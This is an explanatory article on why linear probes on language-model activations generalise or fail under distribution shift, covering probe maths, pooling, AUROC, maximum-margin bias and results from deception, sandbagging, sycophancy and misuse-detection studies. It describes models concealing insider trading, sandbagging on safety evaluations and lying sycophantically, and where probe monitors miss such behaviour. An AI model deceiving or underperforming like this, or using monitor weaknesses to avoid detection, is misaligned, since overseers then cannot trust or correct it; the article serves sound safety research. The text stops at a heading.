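# How linear probes on language model activations generalise: distribution shift, maximum-margin bias, early stopping and feature selection

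## What is a linear probe, and when does it generalise?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a neural network computes while processing it. The property might be whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. Training changes only the classifier, not the network. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents. Developers have also begun to use them as monitors, since the model computes the numbers anyway and the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the misuse probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. They also report that a probe can classify the kind of data it was trained on almost perfectly and still do badly on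 other data.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes on image-recognition networks. They likened probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. On the network ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of validation images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% at the last block. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell with extending the method to language models in 2023, when they trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes fail even on negation.

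### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France" into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from earlier tokens. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, each activation has 4,096 entries.

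We still have to choose a layer and position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used sentences of exactly this form and took activations from the closing full stop, at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B. To choose this location, they ran the model on a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the model towards answering "TRUE". Replacements at the last word and the full stop had a large effect, so the activations there probably carry information about the whole statement.

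Call the chosen activation x. The probe's score is

w·x + b

where w is a vector of weights, one per entry of x, and b is a single number. The dot product w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score grows as x moves along it. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, a flat surface at right angles to w. Above zero the probe predicts "true", below zero "false". The logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) turns a score s into a probability.

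Training needs labelled examples, with y = +1 for a true statement and y = −1 for a false one. The usual loss for one example is the logistic loss,

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

An example on the boundary costs ln 2, about 0.69. One that scores 3 on the correct side costs about 0.05, and one that scores 3 on the wrong side costs about 3.05. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step of size η against the gradient of the average loss L, so that w becomes w − η∇L. For n examples with scores sᵢ, the step works out as

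w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ σ(−yᵢsᵢ) yᵢxᵢ,

and b follows the same rule without the xᵢ. The factor σ(−yᵢsᵢ) is close to 1 for an example the probe gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets right with room to spare, so the hard examples do most of the pulling. It also follows that w is always a weighted sum of training activations. The loss is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

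### Pooling many tokens into one vector

A linear probe accepts only one vector, and a long prompt, unlike a sentence about a city, has no obvious token to take it from. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several solutions to this problem while training probes to detect requests for help with biological weapons.

The simplest method is to average the activations over all T tokens. Because the score is linear, this is the same as averaging the token scores, so a short harmful passage in a long context can have little effect on the result. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful passage score 8 and the other 990 tokens score −1. The mean is −0.91, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues kept the same trained weights but changed how they combined the token scores at test time. They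 converted each token's score to a probability and ran an exponential moving average along the text, giving half the weight to the new token and half to the running value. They took the maximum of that average as the final score, which would exceed 0.99 in the example above. Another variant adds a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and uses the activation at the last token.

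The plain mean did worse than the smallest separate classifier they trained, which needs about 0.6% of the main model's computation. The other two performed at a level between classifiers needing 2% and 9%.

The last sentence of a text can mislead a last-token probe. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for breaches of written regulations in 20 domains, and averaging over all tokens was significantly worse than taking the last token in 15 of them. But adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case reversed the last-token probe's verdict on 72.4% of the violations it had correctly flagged. A sentence suggesting the opposite verdict changed almost nothing when it was placed at the beginning. The pooling rule therefore partly determines what a probe depends on before any training starts.

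### Three ways the data can change

A probe is trained on source data and then used to score different examples, called the target data. In a typical case, from *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), the source data are roleplaying scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers honestly or deceptively. Yoo and Skapars average layer-15 activations over the reply, rescale each entry to zero mean and unit variance, and fit a logistic regression. The targets are two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. The rescaling uses source statistics, so the baseline probe uses no information from the targets. The probe generalises to the extent that its scores still separate deceptive from honest replies in the target data. In these experiments, the separation ranged from fairly good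 to poor.

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. The joint distribution of activations x and labels y factors as p(x)p(y | x), where p(x) describes how often each activation occurs and p(y | x) is the probability of each label given that activation.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes but the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that must then label cartoons of them, where the correct labels are still "cat" and "dog". For language models, the change can be as slight as a typo. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes how typos rotate the activation at the misspelt token, an effect that fades quickly over later tokens, while the model's interpretation of the request stays largely intact. A probe can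 in principle still work after such a shift if its direction separates the classes among the new activations.

A transferable feature is a direction whose relation to the label holds in both the source and target data. A spurious feature predicts the label only in the source. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) formalises the case where only the correlation between a spurious attribute and the label changes. If x is the input, y the label and z the spurious attribute, then p(y) and p(x | y, z) stay the same while p(z | y) changes. In a task that predicts sex from photographs of faces, z might be hair colour if most men in the training photographs have dark hair.

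Marks and Tegmark measured a correlation of this kind in their truth data. Among plain city statements, truth correlates at +0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, since true sentences of this form are also the likely ones. Insert the word "not" and the correlation becomes −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" the most probable country, and the resulting sentence is false. A probe that had latched on to probable text would do well on the first set and tend to rank the second backwards. (The pair does not fit the formal definition exactly, because the negated sentences are also new inputs. Real shifts are usually mixed.)

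**The meaning of the label can change**, so that p(y | x) changes and the same activation should be classified differently. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, distinguishes falsification, concealment and equivocation. If "deceptive" meant only falsification in the source and all three in the target, the label for the same reply that conceals something would change from negative to positive. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest shift for any learning system, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels relate to inputs. The learner needs new information, such as fresh labels. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the target reverses every label, so a classifier that succeeds on one task fails on the other.

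The effect of changing a label's definition has been measured in medical imaging, though not in language models. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of models for pathology images, probes transferred at chance level when the definition of the label changed, and far better when only the hospital changed. A better choice of w cannot fix a mismatch between label definitions, so it is worth checking for one before attributing poor transfer to the probe.

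### Ranking and thresholds

The standard measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. We can compute it by hand for five examples with invented scores.

| Statement | Label | Source score | Score after shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | true | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Hanoi is in Poland | false | 0.9 | 3.9 |
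| Lima is in Peru | true | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| Chicago is in Canada | false | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Tokyo is in Brazil | false | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Two true and three false statements make six true-false pairs. Paris scores above all three false statements, and Lima scores above two of them but below Hanoi. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5, and reversing the order of the scores would give 1/6.

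In the last column, every score is 3 higher. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 5/6, but all three false statements now pass a threshold of zero, where only one did before. Scores all shift by the same amount whenever the target activations differ from the source activations by a common offset δ, because w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Sadhu and colleagues found a milder version in practice. They fitted a direction and a threshold in each of their 20 domains and tested them on every other domain. Mean AUROC fell only from 0.952 within a domain to 0.943 across domains. They had set each threshold to flag 5% of negatives. Across domains, the median false-positive rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of pairings it was at least 26 to 31%. Their remedy is to keep the direction and reset the threshold with some labelled data from the new domain.

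A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly even when its threshold is well placed. *AgentDecept* reports a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979 on recorded runs of a Gemini agent. With the threshold set for 2% false positives on neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it detected only 18.9%. A few harmless turns with very high scores hardly lower the AUROC, but a strict threshold has to be higher than nearly all of those scores. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use a version of AUROC that focuses on false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

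Chance-level AUROC can be well above 0.5. When Sadhu and colleagues put a random direction through their own procedure, which tries 17 layers and keeps the one that does best on validation data, it reached an average AUROC of 0.71. An AUROC of 0.95 is therefore less impressive than it would be if chance level were 0.5.

### Why a perfect fit is cheap

Data are linearly separable when some linear classifier labels every example correctly. This is a strong property in low dimensions, but language model activations often have it simply because they have so many dimensions.

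Suppose the training set has 1,000 activations of 4,096 entries each, and that they are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Stack them as the rows of a matrix X, and put the labels, each +1 or −1, in a vector y. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, use the following weights in a short proof:

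w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Because the rows of X are linearly independent, the 1,000 × 1,000 matrix XXᵀ has an inverse. The scores are then Xw = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y, so every training example's score equals its label, even with b = 0.

The argument holds whatever the labels mean. Take two activations in three dimensions, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For the labels +1 and −1, the formula gives w = (1, −1, 0); for +1 and +1, it gives (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). Both fit exactly. With 1,000 activations there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, and a suitable w exists for each of them, including those chosen by tossing a coin. Wu and colleagues stress that the training data can be separable in this way even when the labels are too noisy for any classifier to be perfect on the population. Alain and Bengio had already warned that a probe's measurements are meaningless if it can fit random labels, and recommended reducing the number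 of features.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more examples than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues trained on roughly 70,000 prompts, so it would apply only if each activation had at least that many entries. The real labels may still be separable in that case, but this depends on the representation. Many probing datasets are far smaller, though. Sadhu and colleagues, for example, fit a direction from ten labelled pairs.

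When the guarantee holds, perfect training accuracy does not show which feature the probe learned. In the example with 1,000 activations, 3,096 independent directions are orthogonal to all the training data. Adding any of them to w leaves every training score unchanged but changes the score of any target activation that has a component along it. Vardi (2022) likewise notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that infinitely many directions label such a training set correctly, but only some of them generalise.

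When many directions separate the training data, the training algorithm determines which one the probe learns. On separable data, the logistic loss keeps shrinking as the weight vector w grows longer but never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore never reaches a minimum, but the direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training example. The length of training therefore affects the probe's final direction. "Early stopping" here means ending the probe's training before that direction has settled, not cutting short a language model's reasoning.

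## How much accuracy do probes lose on new kinds of data?

Many directions can fit the same training data, so measuring how much accuracy a probe keeps on other data requires testing it there. Researchers report losses ranging from almost nothing to a complete reversal of the probe's ranking of examples, sometimes within a single model.

A probe may score low on the target data either because it learned a direction that does not generalise to that data or because no direction at that layer separates the target classes well. Training a second probe on the target data helps distinguish these two causes.

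### Adding the word "not"

In the best-known early example, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reported that Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifiers failed to generalise to negated statements. They attributed the failure to the probing techniques, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that it comes from the language model.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions, so the training and test statements drew on the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, it made almost no difference whether the probe was a logistic regression, a support vector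 machine, a difference-of-means probe or a small neural network. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a probe can pass that threshold while still being of little use.

How well a probe transfers also depends on its layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,116 of Marks and Tegmark's city statements. From layer 4 on, the probes labelled held-out statements of the same form almost perfectly. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to the negated statements.

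Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed a two-direction account of negation in 2024, which Poulis and colleagues extended from one layer to all of them. Write τ = +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, apart from noise, an activation has the form

x = m + τg + τpq,

where m is a constant vector, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose relation to truth flips when the sentence contains "not". Among affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is 2(g + q). Among negated statements it is 2(g − q). If a probe trained on affirmative statements points along g + q, then on negated statements the average score of the true ones exceeds that of the false ones by

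2(g + q)·(g − q) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²).

This is negative whenever q is longer than g. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7 the polarity-dependent direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12 the two were equal, at about 0.33 each, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. On this account the ranking should be backwards in the early layers, near chance around layer 12 and correct later on, which is roughly the order they observed. (The match is only approximate, since a logistic regression need not point exactly along g + q.)

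This complicates the conclusion of Bao and colleagues, who used one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where the two directions were equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. The probes that failed on two of the six topics might have passed a few layers later. Poulis and colleagues did not test any Llama-2 model, so it is unclear whether Llama-2-7B lacks a consistent truth direction or only develops one in deeper layers.

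### What an AUROC below 0.5 implies

An AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, because multiplying the probe's weight vector w by −1 reverses every comparison. This changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so it doesn't help a probe at exactly 0.5. Flipping the sign repairs a reversed ranking, but detecting the reversal takes labelled target data. Without such data, a reversed monitor is worse than a random one because it raises most of its alarms on harmless cases.

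The geometry is simple if the scores in both target classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let Δ be the mean activation of the positive class minus that of the negative class, and let Σ be the covariance matrix within each class, which records how much activations vary in each direction. Then

AUROC = Φ( w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣw) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The numerator is the gap between the two average scores, and the denominator is the noise in comparing one random example from each class. The AUROC falls below 0.5 exactly when w·Δ is negative, that is, when w makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the line from the negative class mean to the positive one. A gap of one standard deviation in the right direction gives an AUROC of 0.76, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 0.24.

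Averaging AUROC over several target datasets can mislead for the same reason. A probe with an AUROC of 1 on one dataset and 0 on another has a mean of 0.5, which equals chance, although neither result is close to it.

### Harder statements and new question formats

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder while keeping the subject the same. At layer 25, a probe trained on plain city facts worked well on negated facts and on two facts joined by "and". It did much worse on counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. Even a probe trained on lists of two cities reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so there was a usable direction that training on lists of two had not found. This is probably because a model can check a list of two by looking up two facts, without counting.

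Results on arithmetic were more mixed. A probe trained on one-operation equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to the simple factual tasks with a mean AUROC of 0.96, but a probe trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65 on three-operation ones. The three-operation task itself is part of the problem. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on three-operation equations reached only 0.59 on held-out ones. If the model does not represent the answer linearly at that layer and token, no linear probe could have transferred well.

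Adding that question to the prompt also changed the direction the probes learned. For simple facts, the probes trained with and without it were almost orthogonal, and probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at certain layers when the question was present. But instructions of this kind helped the probe trained on two-operation equations, which transferred to simple facts at 0.96 with them in the prompt and only weakly on bare statements.

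Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on short factual statements also worked on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. They also used a probe, a support vector machine trained only on factual statements, to filter the model's answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They sampled 20 answers per question and kept those the probe classified as true. Of all sampled answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe kept 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of those it kept were correct, which implies that it accepted about 93% of the correct answers and about 65% of the wrong ones.

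### From false statements to lies

Whether a statement is true and whether a model is lying are different labels, though they often coincide. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on truth also detect lying in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained logistic regressions on layer-33 activations, averaged over the reply, for five types of true and false claims: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out claims of its own type, and the probes transferred well between types. For example, the probe trained on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones.

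The same probes scored about 0.55 on two datasets of lies. To build the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions without context, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. A reply counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, which is called sycophancy. In the honest comparison case, the biography and question were the same, but the user preferred the model's original answer.

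In the second dataset, the user asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie, which changes what the label means. A probe that still measured literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 here, while one that measured honesty relative to the request would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they did neither reliably. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary true and false claims, which would make sense if it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

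A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each one, so this model has a direction that works for all of them. Training on a single type of claim does not find that direction.

Ying and colleagues could account for nearly all the variation in transfer with one number per pair of datasets, a modified cosine between the source probe w_A and a probe w_B trained on the target:

c = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B) ).

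Here Σ is the covariance of the target data. A linear fit on c explained 98% of the variance in target AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine weights all 8,192 dimensions equally, although the activations vary mostly along fewer than 100 of them. Two probes can therefore look unrelated because they differ in directions that hardly affect any score.

The normal model above suggests why c works. If Σ is the covariance within each class, the best possible probe for the target is w_B = Σ⁻¹Δ. Substituting Δ = Σw_B into the AUROC formula gives

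AUROC of w_A on the target = Φ( c · Φ⁻¹(AUROC of w_B on the target) ).

If the target's own probe reaches 0.98, a source probe reaches 0.85 when c = 0.5, performs at chance when c = 0, and falls to 0.27 when c = −0.3. This idealises the finding, since Ying and colleagues used the covariance of the whole test set and fitted a straight line. Computing c requires a probe trained on labelled target data, so c can be used to explain a loss after the fact but not to predict one on unlabelled data.

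Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant, appears to widen the gap. In the base versions of the 70B and 8B Llama models, probes trained on four of the claim types reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, they reached 0.62 and 0.59. In two Qwen models, the same effect appeared only with a stronger ℓ2 penalty on the probe, so it partly depends on how the probe is trained. Ying and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so they did not measure how much accuracy is lost when a developer trains a model further but keeps the old probe. That loss could be larger.

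### Why do two tests of deception probes disagree?

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, obtained some of the best transfer results for any probe. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using two datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one of simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as the model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that gave 1% false positives on unrelated chat data, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. They still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

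In 2026 an independent researcher got a very different result with five open Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researcher ran the replies that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released through each model, averaged the activations over each reply, and trained one probe on each of three datasets: roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging. On held-out data from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Over the 30 transfers to a different dataset, the mean was 0.468.

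That average combines two different failures. All five probes trained on roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had reversed rankings, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273, so their scores still contained quite a lot of information about the new dataset, but with the wrong sign. The other 25 transfers average about 0.52, which is close to chance, so most of those probes provided little usable information.

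The results from the small models don't support model size as the explanation for the disagreement. In the Llama family, larger models had higher AUROC on held-out roleplaying data (0.86 at 1 billion parameters, 0.91 at 3 billion and 0.94 at 8 billion), but the probes did not transfer better to sandbagging. The transfer scores were 0.205, 0.221 and 0.157, respectively. The test did not include the 70B model, so the pattern could still change between 9 and 70 billion parameters. The small models also processed replies written by another model, so their activations could at most reflect deception in that model's text.

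The training data also differed. Ying and colleagues' comparison of probe designs lists Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe as trained on empirical claims, which is consistent with the set with contrasting instructions. The small-model probes were trained on the roleplaying, insider-trading and sandbagging sets. Roleplaying replies are free-form dialogue, while sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions.

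The sandbagging set also confounds deception with the source of the question, because nearly all the deceptive replies are to questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and nearly all the honest ones are to questions from a benchmark of general knowledge. A score based only on the source of the question achieves an AUROC of 0.946. Nobody has established whether the probes use this shortcut, but the possibility makes a high AUROC on these data as hard to interpret as a low one.

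The researcher then tested whether the choice of tokens mattered, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 912 sandbagging replies. One probe used activations averaged over the whole reply, and another used activations averaged over the last four tokens. The researcher also tested a version of each reply in which a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer replaced all the original text, including the reasoning.

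| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original reply | AUROC on fixed sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original replies, changing the pooling rule was enough to remove the reversal. The fixed sentence raised the AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). Formatting tags alone do not seem to be responsible, because deleting them did not meaningfully improve whole-reply transfer in earlier runs on two other models.

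Pooling can therefore explain the reversed ranking in this model, but an AUROC of 0.577 is still far below 0.96. The rest of the gap could come from the training data, model size, or Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' training on each token separately instead of on averages. Telling these causes apart would require the same grid of transfers on the 70B model, as well as replies that each small model wrote itself.

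### Leaving out a whole dataset

Benchmarks for malicious prompts often combine many datasets, so a random split puts examples from every dataset in both the training and test sets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) evaluates detectors more strictly by training on all datasets except one and testing on the one left out. Earlier work on a similar detector had held out types of attack but still trained and tested within the same datasets. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, probes on raw activations reached an AUROC of 0.912, and probes on sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.838.

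*Latent Undertow* tested five probe designs for detecting malicious prompts, using 29 datasets and the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear probe on the last token of the user's message had an AUROC of 0.998 under a random split, but averaged 0.814 on datasets left out of training. The best design, which learns how much weight to give each token, averaged 0.918 on left-out datasets. The loss looks larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the linear probe caught 97.4% of malicious prompts under the random split and 38.9% on left-out datasets, even with the threshold reset for each dataset.

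The 0.998 score was inflated, which explains part of the fall. Only seven of the 29 datasets contain both malicious and harmless prompts, and the averages of 0.814 and 0.918 cover just those seven. Under a random split, most comparisons are between a malicious prompt from one dataset and a harmless prompt from another, so a probe can do well by recognising the dataset. When a probe is tested on a left-out dataset, both prompts in each comparison come from that dataset, so recognising it doesn't help.

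The results also varied widely between datasets. At a fixed threshold, the linear probe classified 97.5% of one left-out benchmark correctly and 21.7% of another. It flagged as malicious 99.6% of the prompts in a harmless dataset of multi-turn tool use and 92.7% in a second harmless tool-use dataset. Several of the malicious datasets consist of attacks hidden in tool calls or agent tasks, so the probe may have learned to associate the format itself with attacks.

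Detectors of hallucination (fabricated or unsupported content in a model's output) do even worse. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that the best published detectors owed much of their performance on the RAGTruth benchmark to a spurious correlation. Once they controlled for it, these detectors did no better than linear probes, and every method they analysed was close to random on new datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend defining hallucination more narrowly and labelling specific passages instead of whole replies. Some of the loss may occur because different datasets use "hallucination" for different errors.

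Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used linear and non-linear probes to predict the proficiency levels of language learners from 6,049 of their essays, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. The probes were trained on the activations of seven embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. The study is a useful comparison because it includes a baseline with no access to activations. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

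The probes' average kappa was 0.587 on held-out essays from the same collections and 0.379 on a collection left out of training, a drop of about 35%. The baseline, which used only essay length, sentence length and word length, fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The baseline's decline suggests that the new collections were harder for any method. In the Italian collection, for example, 775 of the 806 essays have one of two adjacent grades, which leaves little variation to predict and tends to lower kappa.

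Using a larger model did not reduce the loss here either. Averaged over layers, a linear regression's score fell from 0.531 to 0.248 on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 0.588 to 0.446 on E5-Large, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

### Which shifts cost most?

The studies differ in models, layers and probe designs, so their numbers allow only a rough ordering.

| What changed | Model | AUROC on source data | AUROC on target data |
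| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitional to empirical claims | Llama-3.3-70B | above 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Malicious prompts from a left-out dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.814 on average |
| Counting in lists of two cities to lists of five | Llama-3.1-8B | near 1 | 0.57 |
| Factual claims to sycophantic lies | Llama-3.3-70B | above 0.95 | about 0.55 |
| Roleplaying to sandbagging, whole reply averaged | Five models, 1–9B | 0.88–0.91, mean of three datasets | 0.16–0.27 |
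| Affirmative to negated facts, layers 4–10 | Llama-3.1-8B | near 1 | about 0 |

Probes lose little accuracy when the subject changes but the task and the form of the text stay the same. This was true across the five types of claim. It was also true across the 20 domains of regulation that Sadhu and colleagues tested, where mean AUROC fell by less than 0.01. Probes lose a moderate amount of accuracy on average when applied to a dataset from another origin, but this average poorly predicts the loss on any particular dataset.

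Probes lose the most accuracy when a feature that went with the label in the source data no longer does, or goes with the opposite label. For example, adding "not" to a statement reverses its label but leaves most of its wording unchanged. In the sycophancy data, the lie and the honest reply share a question and a biography, which removes many of the cues that a probe could otherwise mistake for dishonesty. The reversed rankings at the bottom of the table are the most harmful for a monitor in use, but they are easier to repair than a score of 0.55 if a few labelled target examples are available.

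A shift's place in this ordering can also depend on the layer. With the same statements, labels and training procedure, negation reverses the probe's ranking of statements at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B but does little damage at layer 25.

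## Which boundary does gradient descent choose when many separate the data?

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, even though the margin appears in neither the loss nor the update rule.

### The theorem

Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, so that w·zᵢ is positive exactly when the probe labels example i correctly, and leave out the constant b for now. The distance from an example to the boundary is w·zᵢ/‖w‖, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. Making w longer or shorter doesn't move the boundary, so we can fix the smallest w·zᵢ at 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and maximising it means finding the shortest w that still satisfies every constraint:

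ŵ = the shortest w with w·zᵢ ≥ 1 for all i.

The examples with ŵ·zᵢ = 1 lie closest to the boundary and are called support vectors.

The theorem has three conditions. The data must be linearly separable. The loss must be smooth and decreasing, with a slope that shrinks exponentially at large scores, as the slope of the logistic loss does. The step size η must be constant and small enough (for the average logistic loss, below 8n/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix). Then, from any starting point, the weights after t steps are

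w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) grows no faster than ln ln t, and for almost every dataset stays bounded. The first term eventually dwarfs the second, so w(t)/‖w(t)‖ converges to ŵ/‖ŵ‖.

The weights grow without limit because the loss has no finite minimum. Since the data are separable, some vector w* satisfies w*·zᵢ > 0 for every i. Each gradient descent step adds a positive multiple of every zᵢ to w, so the step has a positive dot product with w*, and the gradient cannot be zero at any finite w. But with small enough steps, gradient descent on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, which can happen only if every w·zᵢ goes to infinity.

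The constant b changes the result slightly. It is usually included by appending a 1 to every activation, and the theorem then holds in the extended space. But the limit minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas a standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone. The two boundaries can differ noticeably when the data lie far from the origin and the boundary needs a large b.

### Why the nearest examples take over

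Each update moves w along a weighted sum of the zᵢ, in which example i has weight σ(−w·zᵢ). This weight is close to exp(−w·zᵢ) once the score w·zᵢ is large. Suppose the direction of w has settled but its length keeps growing, so that w ≈ g·u for a fixed vector u and an increasing number g. If we rescale u so that the smallest value of u·zᵢ is 1, the examples nearest the boundary have weight about e⁻ᵍ, and an example twice as far away has weight about e⁻²ᵍ. When g = 5, the farther example has less than 1% of the weight of a nearest one, and this percentage keeps falling as g grows.

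In the long run, then, the updates are positive combinations of the nearest examples only. Because w grows without limit, these updates also swamp the starting point and everything that happened early in training, so u itself must be a positive combination of the nearest examples. That is,

u = Σᵢ αᵢzᵢ, with αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever u·zᵢ > 1.

These are the optimality conditions for the problem that defines ŵ. The problem is convex and has only one solution, so u = ŵ.

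This sketch assumes that the direction of w converges, which the full proof must establish. The same argument explains why w grows logarithmically. If w ≈ ŵ ln t, each support vector has a weight of about exp(−ln t) = 1/t in the gradient, and steps of size 1/t add up to about ln t.

Almost every dataset has at most as many support vectors as dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, this bound allows every example to be a support vector. If they all are, "the nearest examples" are the entire training set, and every score equals its label. The maximum-margin classifier is then the vector w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, which Wu and colleagues used to prove that such data are separable.

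### Three points in the plane

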